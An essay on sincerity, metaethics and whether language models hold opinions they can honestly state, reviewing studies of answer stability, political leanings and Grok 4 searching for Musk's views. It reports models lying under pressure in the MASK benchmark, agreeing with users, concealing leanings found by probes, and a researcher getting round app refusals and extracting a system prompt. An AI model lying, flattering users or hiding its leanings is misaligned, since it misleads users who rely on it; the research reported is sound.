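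In *Straight talk*, Eriksson (2009) describes the usual account of sincerity, which the philosopher John Searle defended. On this account, a speech act is sincere if the speaker has the state of mind it expresses. "Thanks" expresses gratitude, so it is sincere when the speaker is grateful. In *Sincerity and Expressivism*, Ridge (2006) proposes instead that a speech act is sincere if the speaker believes she has the state of mind that she believes it expresses.

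Eriksson shows the difference with people who misjudge their own minds. Michael wrongly believes that he likes cherries and says, "Cherries, yummy". On the usual account he is not sincere, because he lacks the liking that his words express, even though he is presenting himself as he believes he is. Sara likes vanilla ice cream but believes that she dislikes it. She wants to stop production at an ice-cream factory that admits only enthusiasts, so she tells the guards, "Vanilla ice-cream, yummy". On the usual account she is sincere, even though she is trying to deceive them. On Ridge's account Michael is sincere and Sara is not, which is the more natural verdict.

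The other "believes" in Ridge's definition covers people who misunderstand their own words. Elvis thinks "Sorry" expresses shame rather than regret. He says it to Priscilla because he feels ashamed, and on Ridge's account he is sincere.

An expressivist can use this account to explain how someone could sincerely say "Euthanasia should be legal" without believing in any moral fact. The speaker has to believe that she supports legalisation and that her words express that support. She may discover, when parliament debates a bill, that she never supported legalisation, but she was still sincere when she spoke. Eriksson thinks sincerity sometimes takes more. A speaker usually also intends to inform her listener about her state of mind, and she may need a proper justification for what she expresses.

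Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit object that this kind of sincerity undermines expressivism. If people should make a moral claim only when they believe that they have a certain attitude, then the claim expresses that belief and is true whenever the belief is. In *Reply to Ridge* (1999), they conclude that expressivism turns into subjectivism, on which moral claims report the speaker's attitudes. Ridge (1999) had answered that words can express a belief without stating it. "Have you stopped smoking?" expresses the speaker's belief that the listener has smoked, but the question isn't true or false. This is a good reply because it shows that a rule for using a sentence properly needn't be part of what the sentence states. Ridge also points out that someone can admit to approving of a thing and still wonder whether it is really good.

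*Expressivism and Moore's Paradox* raises another objection to expressivism by comparing moral claims with ordinary ones. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd. If moral claims express attitudes in the way that ordinary claims express beliefs, "Euthanasia is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it" should sound just as absurd. That sentence is strange, but it could be the confession of someone who thinks euthanasia is wrong and doesn't yet feel any disapproval. If listeners can make sense of it in that way, they probably take a moral claim to express more than an attitude.

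### If "true" adds nothing

Many later expressivists do call moral claims true, often relying on minimalism about truth, the view that "It is true that p" means no more than "p". Someone who says euthanasia should be legal can then add "and that's true" without committing herself to anything further. Sinclair (2006) extends the idea to belief in *The moral belief problem*. He calls any state of mind a "minimal belief" if people express it by sincerely asserting a sentence with the grammar of a factual statement. Support for legalisation would count as a minimal belief, and the belief norm would then require little more than sincerity.

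Under minimalism, the truth norm permits a speaker to say that euthanasia should be legal only if euthanasia should be legal. Anyone who sincerely supports legalisation will think that she meets this condition, so the norm requires nothing of her beyond sincerity. Someone who believes that euthanasia is legal in Belgium will likewise think that she meets the condition for saying so, but she can look up Belgian law, and the norm gives her a reason to do so. A supporter of legalisation can re-examine her reasons and check the facts behind them, but she can't look up whether euthanasia should be legal.

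The norm still matters when people judge one another. Kölbel shows this by restating it without the word "true": if not-p, it is a mistake to believe that p. Someone who thinks euthanasia should not be legal must then conclude that a supporter of legalization is mistaken, and the supporter must conclude the same about her. If a developer asked raters to score answers about euthanasia for truthfulness, each rater would apply this norm correctly by marking down the answers she disagreed with.

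An expressivist could also make sense of the other two norms. She might take "I know that euthanasia should be legal" to mean, roughly, that no further information would change the speaker's mind, which is more than sincerity requires. She could call support for legalisation unreasonable if it rested on a misreading of Dutch records.

### If there are no moral facts

If error theory is correct, the truth and knowledge norms forbid asserting "Euthanasia should be legal", "Euthanasia should be banned" or "Slavery is wrong". An error theorist can still oppose slavery. Joyce explains in *Moral Fictionalism* that an error theorist who denies that punching babies is morally wrong also denies that it is morally permissible, and may want the law to punish it severely.

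The belief norm is more lenient. Most people believe that slavery is wrong, and the norm permits them to say so even if they are all mistaken. The reasonable-belief norm probably also permits this for people who have never had reason to doubt that there are moral facts. Neither norm permits a convinced error theorist to say that slavery is wrong, because she doesn't believe it and thinks the evidence is against it.

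In *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory*, Lutz describes the social difficulty this causes. Errol has just finished a dissertation defending error theory. His friend Rachel, watching a news report about a serial killer, exclaims, "God, this is awful! Isn't that right, Errol?" If he says that nothing is really awful, he may lose a friend. He could say "I hate serial killers", which is true, but she may notice that he hasn't answered her question.

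Joyce's answer is fictionalism, the proposal that error theorists keep using moral language without believing it. He imagines an error theorist named David who says that baby-punching is morally wrong when someone asks him about it. Joyce admits that David is lying but considers the lie harmless, because David does oppose baby-punching and a lecture on metaethics would probably leave the questioner less sure of his opposition. But if the questioner wanted to know whether David believes in moral facts, the same answer would be seriously misleading.

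Joyce also describes a community of error theorists who talk and even think in moral terms as a kind of pretence, because moral thinking is quick and makes it harder for people to talk themselves into something they would regret. Since everyone knows about the pretence, nobody who says "That's wrong" is asserting anything or lying.

The pretence is honest only if the listeners know about it, and most people who ask whether something is wrong want a sincere answer. When the question is about slavery, the deception does little harm, because the listener correctly learns which side the speaker is on. It could do more harm when the question is about euthanasia. Someone might change her vote, or her advice to a dying parent, because she mistook the answer for a moral conviction. Joyce's fictionalist would admit the pretence if someone pressed him seriously enough, but a listener who suspects nothing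 has no reason to press him.

Other philosophers offer error theorists different advice. According to Evers's review of Jonas Olson's book *Moral Error Theory*, Olson recommends keeping moral beliefs and assertions in practical life and reserving scepticism for settings such as the seminar room. A person who managed this would satisfy the belief norm whenever she made a moral claim. Lutz objects that Olson is recommending that people either contradict themselves or constantly change their minds. Listeners could also complain that they were relying on a claim the speaker was ready to deny in a seminar. Svoboda's *Why Moral Error Theorists Should Become Revisionary Moral Expressivists* suggests using moral language to express attitudes instead of stating supposed facts. This avoids falsehood, but listeners would need to know that the speaker had changed what she meant.

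An error theorist can avoid much of the trouble by saying what she does believe. She can say that slavery causes terrible suffering and that she would fight to prevent it. She can also make conditional claims, which Lutz accepts as unproblematic. A claim like this one can be true even if there are no moral facts: "If you want dying patients to have a choice, and you want to protect those who might feel pressured, this bill would serve you better than a ban."

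### The grid

Each row of the table shows when each norm permits someone to say "Euthanasia should be legal" if a particular metaethical view is correct.

| If this view is correct | Truth norm | Knowledge norm | Belief norm | Reasonable-belief norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Permits it only if euthanasia should in fact be legal. | Permits it only if she knows this, which disagreement makes hard to claim. | Permits it if she believes it. | Permits it if her reasons are good enough despite the disagreement. |
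| Relativism | Permits it if it is true by the standard she means. Honesty also requires her to make the standard clear. | Permits it if she knows that the standard supports legalisation. | Permits it if she believes that the standard does. | Permits it if she has good evidence that the standard does. |
| Expressivism | Doesn't apply, on Ayer's view. With minimalism, adds nothing to sincerity for the speaker. | Doesn't apply, on Ayer's view. A later expressivist might require support that more information wouldn't change. | Requires only sincerity: she believes that she supports legalisation and that her words express this. | Requires support that doesn't rest on poor factual evidence. |
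| Error theory | Forbids it, along with "Slavery is wrong". | Forbids it, along with "Slavery is wrong". | Permits it if she believes it, which a consistent error theorist doesn't. | Permits it if she has good reason to believe it, which a convinced error theorist thinks she lacks. |

The belief norm varies least from row to row because it depends on the speaker's state of mind rather than on whether there are moral facts. A developer who doesn't want to take sides in metaethics might therefore prefer it, but it is useful only if the speaker has beliefs or attitudes.

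### When the speaker is unsure about metaethics

A thoughtful speaker may not know which row of the table she is in. Philosophers use the word "credence" for a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose a speaker has a credence of 0.5 that there are moral facts. She also has a credence of 0.7 that, if there are, euthanasia should be legal, which leaves 0.3 for the opposite answer. Her credences are then:

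- Euthanasia should be legal: 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35
- Euthanasia should not be legal: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15
- Neither moral claim is true: 0.5

The remaining 0.5 covers the possibility that both claims are false and the possibility that they are neither true nor false because they presuppose moral facts that do not exist. *On the Alleged Error* (2023) discusses some error theorists who hold the second view.

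The speaker considers it more than twice as likely that euthanasia should be legal as that it shouldn't, but she also has a credence of 0.65 that "Euthanasia should be legal" isn't true. If she answers "Yes", she asserts something she thinks is probably untrue. "Probably" has the same problem, while "No" suggests she leans towards a ban. Even Goldberg's relaxed standard for philosophical debate requires a credence above one half.

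"It's more likely that euthanasia should be legal than that it shouldn't" is accurate, but many listeners would take it to mean that legalisation is probably right. "I don't know" is accurate too, but it leaves out which way the speaker leans. She could be both accurate and informative by saying, "I'm not sure this question has a right answer. If it does, I'd put the chance that euthanasia should be legal at about 70%." If she supports legalisation, she can say so as well, since she can support something without there being a moral fact about it.

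Someone deciding how to vote may care mostly about the 70%. If there are no moral facts, neither vote is morally better, so that possibility gives the voter no moral reason to choose either. A speaker with these credences could therefore recommend voting for legalisation even though she won't assert that euthanasia should be legal. She would have to present this as advice about what to do under uncertainty.

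The same arithmetic gives an awkward result for slavery. Suppose the speaker is 99.9% sure that slavery is wrong if there are moral facts. Her credence that slavery is wrong is 0.5 × 0.999, or just under one half. A rule against asserting anything she thinks is probably untrue would stop her from condemning slavery as well as from endorsing euthanasia. If she flatly condemns slavery but declines to answer about euthanasia, doubt about moral facts can't explain why she treats them differently. The reason is that, if there are moral facts, she is almost certain about slavery but only 70% sure about euthanasia, so it would be more candid to say that euthanasia is a hard question.

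### "There is no fact" as an excuse

People sometimes call a question a matter of opinion when much of it is factual. A good deal of the disagreement over euthanasia, for example, is about whether safeguards catch patients who feel pressured and how well palliative care relieves suffering at the end of life. As Kölbel explains, Ayer went further and held that people never really dispute about values, and that when they seem to, any real dispute is about a related question of fact. That is too strong as a description of the euthanasia debate, but someone who says only that euthanasia is a question of values leaves out evidence that could change a listener's mind. Similarly, whom to support in a war depends partly on values, but also on facts such as who invaded whom.

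Facts can settle more of a dispute when the two sides share more values. In an exchange that Evers describes, Stephen Finlay argues that people rarely meet anyone who shares few or none of their values, so they can usually argue from common ground. Olson replies that public debates between conservatives and feminists, or socialists and neo-liberals, reveal fundamental disagreement. Evers finds this unconvincing, because such opponents may still share enough values to make arguing worthwhile.

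Both sides of the euthanasia debate usually want to relieve suffering and protect frail patients, so they can learn from each other which law would do that better. But one side may also believe that a doctor must never kill a patient, however well the safeguards work. A speaker who has explained the evidence can honestly say that this disagreement remains, as long as she doesn't claim it was the whole question.

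Other value questions have answers that almost nobody doubts. Suppose a user asks a model whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun, and the model replies that philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts. The reply is true, but it misleads as Mary's remark about Valentino's illness did, because it suggests there is a serious case for torture. Realists, relativists and expressivists can all explain why a sincere person may answer "Yes", and an error theorist such as Joyce would still want to stop the torturer.

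However, it isn't enough that an answer seems obvious. Aristotle defended slavery, and many educated people after him saw nothing wrong with it. Agreement among people who know the facts but differ in their other values is better evidence. Such people now agree that slavery is wrong, but they disagree about euthanasia, so neither a supporter nor an opponent of it can honestly present her answer as obvious.

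## Does a language model have opinions that it could state honestly?

Norms of assertion assume that a speaker makes assertions, and the belief norm also assumes that the speaker has beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether language models do either. If models do neither, a chatbot that outputs "I think euthanasia should be legal" may not be honest or dishonest, although a user could still rely on the answer.

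### Do models assert anything?

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, developers adjust chatbots to give informative answers, and people keep using them because the answers are often informative. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words, such as asking, warning and telling stories, and a false sentence worries people mainly when a chatbot presents it as fact. Third, a chatbot can usually defend a claim when a user challenges it, explain the reasons for it and withdraw it if it turns out to be unsupported, much as people do when they assert something.

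Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that this isn't enough, because a speaker can assert something only if others can sanction it for breaking the norms of assertion. As Williams and Bayne set out the argument, a speaker is open to sanction only if:

- listeners keep track of how credible the speaker is;
- the speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do;
- losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

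Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and some chatbots may be sensitive to their judgments, since developers train them on human ratings of their answers. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to complaints, but it doesn't seem to assert anything, and pressing the button doesn't seem to punish it. They suggest that a system probably has to be conscious, or care about something, for anything to be bad for it.

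One reply is that the company behind the chatbot makes the assertions. Philip Nickel compares machine speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour and is responsible for what she says. Williams and Bayne object that usually nobody has the father's role for a general-purpose chatbot, because an algorithm composes each answer without anyone approving it. The comparison works better for a police department that takes responsibility for every traffic fine its system issues. A company that sells a chatbot hardly takes responsibility for everything the chatbot tells people about euthanasia.

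Fintan Mallory proposes that users are playing a kind of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who can assert things. Williams and Bayne think this makes chatbots too much like calculators, since people could also pretend a calculator is talking to them.

Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today may only partly understand the word and may know little about what her listener knows. Losing credibility isn't clearly bad for her either. Still, she is partway to making assertions, and Williams and Bayne think chatbots are too, though with different strengths and weaknesses. If so, the sanction argument shows only that chatbots lack one feature of full assertion.

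Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, would rather change the theory of assertion. According to Williams and Bayne, Cappelen and Dever suspect that existing theories are "parochial", or too closely tied to accidental features of human communication, and predict that philosophers could find a more abstract notion that fits machines. Williams and Bayne reply that somebody would have to develop this notion and show that it is better than the existing ones. Broadening the notion of assertion also wouldn't show that a chatbot has any view to be sincere about. A broad enough notion might cover a credit-scoring program that gives a mortgage applicant a low score, but few people would ask whether the program was sincere.

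### Honesty if a model only quasi-asserts

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, discusses a fallback position for people who think that chatbots inform us as human speakers do. They can grant that a chatbot has no beliefs or intentions and call its output "quasi-assertion", which passes on information as an assertion would. Travellers learn the same thing from an airport announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it, and Almotahari quotes Freiman and Miller, who ask why only the employee's announcement should count as an assertion.

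Almotahari rejects the comparison, arguing that people pass on knowledge by cooperating, and that this requires "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. We owe this respect to anyone who shows it to us. We don't owe it to present-day models, so they can't be showing it to us, and therefore they don't assert. This argument will mostly persuade people who are already sure that they owe models nothing, because anyone who is unsure whether a model can show respect has the same reason to be unsure whether we owe it any.

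If chatbots only quasi-assert, they may inform people the way reliable clocks do, as Almotahari suggests. A clock can be wrong but not dishonest, because it has no beliefs to misrepresent. Similarly, a chatbot that misstated the number of euthanasia deaths in the Netherlands would be inaccurate rather than insincere, but its answer would still fail a standard of truthfulness.

An opinion about euthanasia is harder to treat like a clock reading. People give weight to a friend's opinion partly because the friend has considered the question and stands by the answer. If nobody stands by a chatbot's "I think euthanasia should be legal", the statement gives the user a false impression of what she is relying on. The company that trained the chatbot to talk this way would be responsible for that impression, even if the company has asserted nothing about euthanasia.

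The model could still be honest in a weaker sense, if its answer matches whatever normally guides its answers. Researchers can investigate this without deciding whether that guide is really a belief. Williams and Bayne cite work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found patterns in the internal activity of two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. The patterns therefore play at least part of the role that beliefs play in people.

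### How the MASK benchmark defines a belief

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of this thinner kind to test whether models lie. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives to a factual question when nobody is pressing it to lie, provided this answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also direct a traveller to Paris if asked the way to the French capital.

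Each of the 1,500 test items contains a claim, such as one about the US poverty rate, and a prompt that pressures the model to misstate it. The testers also ask about the claim neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. Another model reads the replies and records which answer, if any, each reply commits to. If the neutral replies conflict or show no knowledge, the testers record "no belief". The model has lied if its answer under pressure contradicts its belief. Lying rates for ten leading models ranged from about 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

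Ren and colleagues leave out questions whose answers are subjective or widely debated. But their test for lying compares what a model says with what it believes, so it doesn't need a correct answer and could be used on a question like euthanasia. Testers would ask the model three times, in neutral terms, whether euthanasia should be legal. They might also ask whether a court should punish a doctor who ended a dying patient's life at the patient's request. If the model favoured legalisation every time but told a bishop that euthanasia should be illegal, it would count as having lied to him.

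That verdict might be unfair. A bishop's faith may be a reason to give him different advice, though it is no reason to change the Dutch figures. A relativist could say that the model didn't contradict itself, because it answered the testers by one standard and the bishop by another, though it should have told the bishop which standard it was using.

The test would also reveal little about a model that replied, "Some people favour legalisation and others oppose it." The MASK rules treat such statements as non-committal, so the testers would probably record "no belief". They would get the same result from a model with no leaning and from one with a strong leaning that it has learned in training not to show.

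Consistent answers don't guarantee a belief either. A company could write "Euthanasia should be legal" into the system prompt, and the model might then give the same answer to every neutral question about euthanasia.

### What would count as an opinion?

A test for opinions would need to rule out answers that depend on the wording of a question or on instructions that someone has just supplied. It could look for:

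- **Stability:** the model gives the same answer when someone repeats the question, rewords it, translates it or hints at the answer they want.
- **Coherence:** its answers to related questions fit together. A model that favours legal euthanasia shouldn't also recommend prosecuting doctors who follow the rules.
- **Survival without sources:** it gives the same answer after testers remove the search results and the system prompt.

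All of these tests are matters of degree, and people would sometimes fail them too. A view that doesn't survive without sources may still be an opinion. A juror couldn't reach a verdict without the evidence presented in court, but she has an opinion once she has heard it. It matters whether the sources give a model facts to weigh or supply the conclusion, as Musk's posts may have done for Grok 4.

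### How stable are the answers?

Most current models usually give the same answer when someone repeats a question. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asked eight models the same first-person questions about persuasion three times each. GPT-5.5 gave three identical judgements in 89.8% of cases. The least stable model, MiniMax-M2.5, did so in 58.5%.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eight models' answers on 119 positions. On average, a model disagreed with itself 13% of the time and with other models 22% of the time. Claude Opus 5 disagreed with itself 5% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Flash 21%. The researchers also paraphrased an 18-item questionnaire, and the models' average scores hardly changed. But an average can stay the same while individual answers change, so this result is better evidence of a steady outlook than of a steady opinion on any one question.

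Models gave less stable answers to moral dilemmas in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). The study took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, who was to blame. Small edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. That is about what chance would produce, since 4% to 13% of verdicts varied without any edit. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%.

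Changing the task affected the verdicts more. On a sample of 1,200 cases, the researchers tried three ways of asking for a judgement, including one that gave the model only the story and no instructions. A model reached the same verdict all three ways just 35.7% of the time. Some of this disagreement may come from the scoring, because another model sorted the free-form replies into categories, and human annotators agreed on only about two thirds of a sample. Even so, the verdicts were least stable in morally ambiguous cases, where a user is most likely to want an opinion.

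Political answers show a similar mixture. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries. They asked nine models about each post in five multiple-choice formats, such as whether the model agreed with it or supported it. A model's stance on a post sometimes changed with the prompt, so they treated the five answers as reliable only if at least four matched and none took the opposite side. The researchers note that Paul Röttger and colleagues found in 2024 that paraphrasing a question can change a model's measured stance, so newer models haven't entirely overcome the problem.

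Translation can change answers too. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the models' political positions changed with the prompt. Grok-3-mini was the most persistent model and Mistral-7B the least. When an issue involved countries with different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language the user wrote in. A model that backs Russia when asked in Russian and Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian would mislead either user by saying it has a view on the war.

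A model can have a reliable political leaning without a reliable opinion on each issue. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote on parliamentary motions. Rewording the prompt sometimes reversed smaller models' votes, but their overall political position stayed about the same. Such a model might change its answer about a particular euthanasia bill when the question is reworded, even though its answers to a hundred bills would still lean the same way.

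### Answers that follow the user

Users often reveal what they hope to hear. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 45 models by adding short tags to otherwise identical statements. When the tag made the user sound sure, newer models resisted. It made an early GPT model 4 percentage points more likely to agree and a later one 28 points less likely. When the tag made the user sound tentative, all 45 models agreed more often than with neutral wording, by an average of 19.6 points.

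A model that agrees with everyone may still have a leaning of its own. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested six models on 220 contested questions. On public policy, three adopted the user's position and strengthened it, one overrode it and two declined to reach a verdict. They then used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on a model that followed the user's politics almost perfectly. The probe was 88% accurate at identifying the side the model itself takes, compared with a baseline of 53%.

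A probe can pick up information that a model doesn't use, so this result alone doesn't show that the model's leaning affects its advice. Pradhan and colleagues therefore pushed the internal activity in the opposite direction. The advice reversed in two of the three models they could examine this way, which suggests that the leaning helps to shape the advice in those two. So a model that changes its answer for each user may still have a hidden leaning.

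### Do the answers fit together?

There is less evidence about coherence, and it is less favourable. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models' answers to abstract political questions with their positions on concrete policies, and found that the measured bias depends on which test researchers use. A model might strongly endorse personal freedom in the abstract but take a moderate position on a euthanasia bill. Those answers can be consistent, because a person can value choice and still think that a particular bill protects patients badly. But the finding means that nobody can safely infer a model's view of a law from its stated principles.

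*To Manipulate or Not* (2026) compared models' stated ratings of a claim with the positions they took while debating it with another model. The two matched in only about a third of the cases that could be compared, although the rate differed greatly between pairs of models. A user who heard a model argue would therefore often have been wrong about its rating. The debates were about a claim of human causation rather than a question of value, so models might do better or worse on a question such as euthanasia. Debating also invites a speaker to play a part.

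### Voting advice with and without web search

The clearest test of whether a model gives the same answer without sources comes from the US midterm elections of November 2026. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, quotes the prompt's instructions: "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT picked the Democrat in 97%. They agreed in fewer than 10% of the races.

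Neither model simply followed local opinion. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. But Grok was more likely to suggest the Democrat when the Republican candidate faced a controversy, such as a sexual harassment claim.

Both models had searched the web before answering. Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative group, in 23%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. At TechCrunch's request, Parikh later repeated 30 of the races with web search turned off:

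| Model, without web search | Democrat | Republican | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3 | 0 | 27 |

Parikh concluded that GPT "has mostly decided already", because its preference is in the weights, the numbers set in training. He thinks Grok's result depends on what it searches for and which sources it finds.

GPT's answers look like a party preference from training, though it may also have remembered something about the better-known candidates. Grok's refusals are harder to interpret. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) explains that a model's training ends well before polling day, so it has to get current facts about a race from the web. A careful voter who knew little about two candidates might also refuse to choose, even if she had strong political views. The study also found that every request to Grok carried about 1,240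 tokens, or pieces of text, that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't see. If these contained instructions, they might explain some of Grok's behaviour with or without the web.

The high percentages don't show how strong either model's preference is. A voter who slightly prefers one party will still choose it every time she has to pick one. An indifferent voter would be more likely to split her choices, so GPT's answers are evidence of a preference, though possibly a weak one.

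OpenAI objected that the study doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Its spokesperson told TechCrunch that ChatGPT "is designed to be objective by default", and that the researchers had used a developer interface, which lets programmers send prompts directly to a model, and demanded a recommendation. The consumer apps for both models refused to say whom to support. OpenAI's objection is fair about what most voters will see, but it doesn't show that the model has no preference, since a model can refuse to state one. Parikh later got around the apps' refusals with simple prompts, and the recommendations largely matched his earlier results. He also argued that a preference could affect answers to less direct questions, such as which election issues matter most.

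### One-sided answers

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions, without asking them to choose a candidate. It recorded whether each short answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Even Arya, which the social media company Gab markets as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments in 50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

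The Post's test measured which arguments a model includes, not which side it favours. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, but this is little evidence that Gemini supports conquest more than the other models do. Pradhan and colleagues found that all six of their models could argue either side of a question at full strength, with no measurable trace of the side they otherwise took. The Decoder notes that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus, so a one-sided answer may sometimes just be accurate.

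Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* adds that the Post looked only at short answers and didn't study how people voted. Google told the Post that it builds Gemini to avoid favouring any ideology, and Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally. The results are better evidence that the models fall short of those aims than that they have convictions. A one-sided answer can steer a user whether or not the model has an opinion.

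Balanced answers are equally hard to interpret. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) asked six models to write about 107 issues in the Swedish election. On 77 of the issues, most of GPT's texts were neutral or ambivalent. A model could produce this stable pattern either because it has no leaning or because its training keeps its leaning out of what it writes.

### When is "I don't have opinions" true?

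"I don't have an opinion about euthanasia" is a claim about the model, not about euthanasia. It is true or false whichever metaethical view is correct, so the usual norms of assertion apply. But the claim is ambiguous, because "opinion" can mean a conviction that someone holds and cares about, or just a settled tendency to favour one side. A user worried about bias mostly wants to know about the tendency.

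If "opinion" means a settled tendency, a model can truthfully deny having an opinion on a question when its answer depends on details that shouldn't matter and nothing inside it consistently favours one side. Suppose such a model supports legal euthanasia when a patient's son tells the story and opposes it when a neighbour does. "I think euthanasia should be legal" would be misleading, and "I don't have a settled view on this" would be accurate. This doesn't justify the model in denying that it has any opinions, since it may condemn slavery in every wording and language that testers try.

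A model's denial that it has political leanings is false if it reliably favours one side. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 24 of 30 races without any search results that supported that choice. If it told a voter that it had no political leanings, she would have good reason to feel misled when she learned of those choices. Explaining that "leanings" meant conscious convictions wouldn't help much, because she wanted to know whether its answers would be even-handed.

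A model that falsely denies having opinions may be mistaken rather than lying, like Michael, who wrongly believes that he likes cherries. Developers can train a model to deny having opinions without training away its preferences, and the model may not be able to detect them. The denial is also poor evidence that the model has no opinions, since developers could just as easily train it to claim strong ones.

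If "opinion" means a conviction that the model cares about, nobody can currently tell whether a language model has opinions. That depends on whether models care about anything, which stable answers can't establish. A model that flatly says "I don't have opinions" or "I do" is then claiming more than anyone knows.

Outsiders may also be unable to check whether a model has opinions in the ordinary sense of the word. If a company trains a model to decline political questions and doesn't let outside researchers inspect its internal activity, they may see only refusals. The company can find out more easily because it can ask the same question in hundreds of wordings, remove the system prompt and use probes. If these tests revealed a preference, the company could train the model to say, "When people make me choose, I usually pick the Democrat. I don't know whether that counts as having an opinion."

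## Why would a model told to seek the truth look up its owner's opinions?

A model without an opinion can decline to give one or look for someone else's. In July 2025, Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's views. Musk had said at the launch that he wanted a maximally truth-seeking AI, and Grok's reasoning included that goal just before the search.

### What Grok 4 did

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it can search both the web and X, Musk's social network. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, a post on his weblog, recorded one run in full. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, had heard that the model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions, so he bought a subscription and tried it himself. It happened on his first attempt.

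He asked, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict", and told Grok to answer in one word. Grok then went through these steps:

1. It noted that the topic was controversial and wrote, "As Grok, I don't have personal opinions, but I'm built to seek truth."
2. It searched for Musk's stance on the conflict.
3. It searched X for Musk's own posts containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas". The two searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts.
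4. It wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and that it was checking whether his views "guide the answer".
5. It answered "Israel".

The answer didn't mention Musk. A user could find out about the searches only by expanding the panel that shows Grok's reasoning.

Other people also saw Grok look up Musk's views. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about the conflict, 54 of Grok's 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). TechCrunch's *Grok 4 seems to consult Elon Musk to answer controversial questions* reports that its tests repeatedly produced similar searches on other topics, including immigration. But a question about the best type of mango produced no such search, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

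Grok didn't always look up Musk's views, even on the same question. Willison reproduces a run in which another user asked for a one-word answer about Israel and Palestine, and Grok looked for its own past statements instead. It found no recent posts by Grok on X, searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict", and answered "Palestine".

Willison also changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support". Grok ignored the instruction to answer in one word, ran five searches and wrote a long reply with a table of arguments for each side. The table's last column, headed "Balanced/Substantiated Reality", leaned towards Israel in every row, but the reply gave reasons that a reader could check, unlike the one-word answer "Israel".

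### Grok's instructions and xAI's fix

Willison asked Grok to repeat its system prompt, and it did. For controversial questions that needed a search, the prompt told Grok to find "a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders" and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Another line told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Neither the prompt nor the instructions for the search tool mentioned Musk's opinions. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of ideological bias in language models, prints a copy of the prompt that includes the same line about sources.

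The line about media bias was new, but Fortune (2025) reported that an update two months earlier had already warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Grok still needed sources to rely on, and the prompt didn't name any alternatives to the media. That may have made Grok more likely to consult Musk's posts, but nobody has shown that it did.

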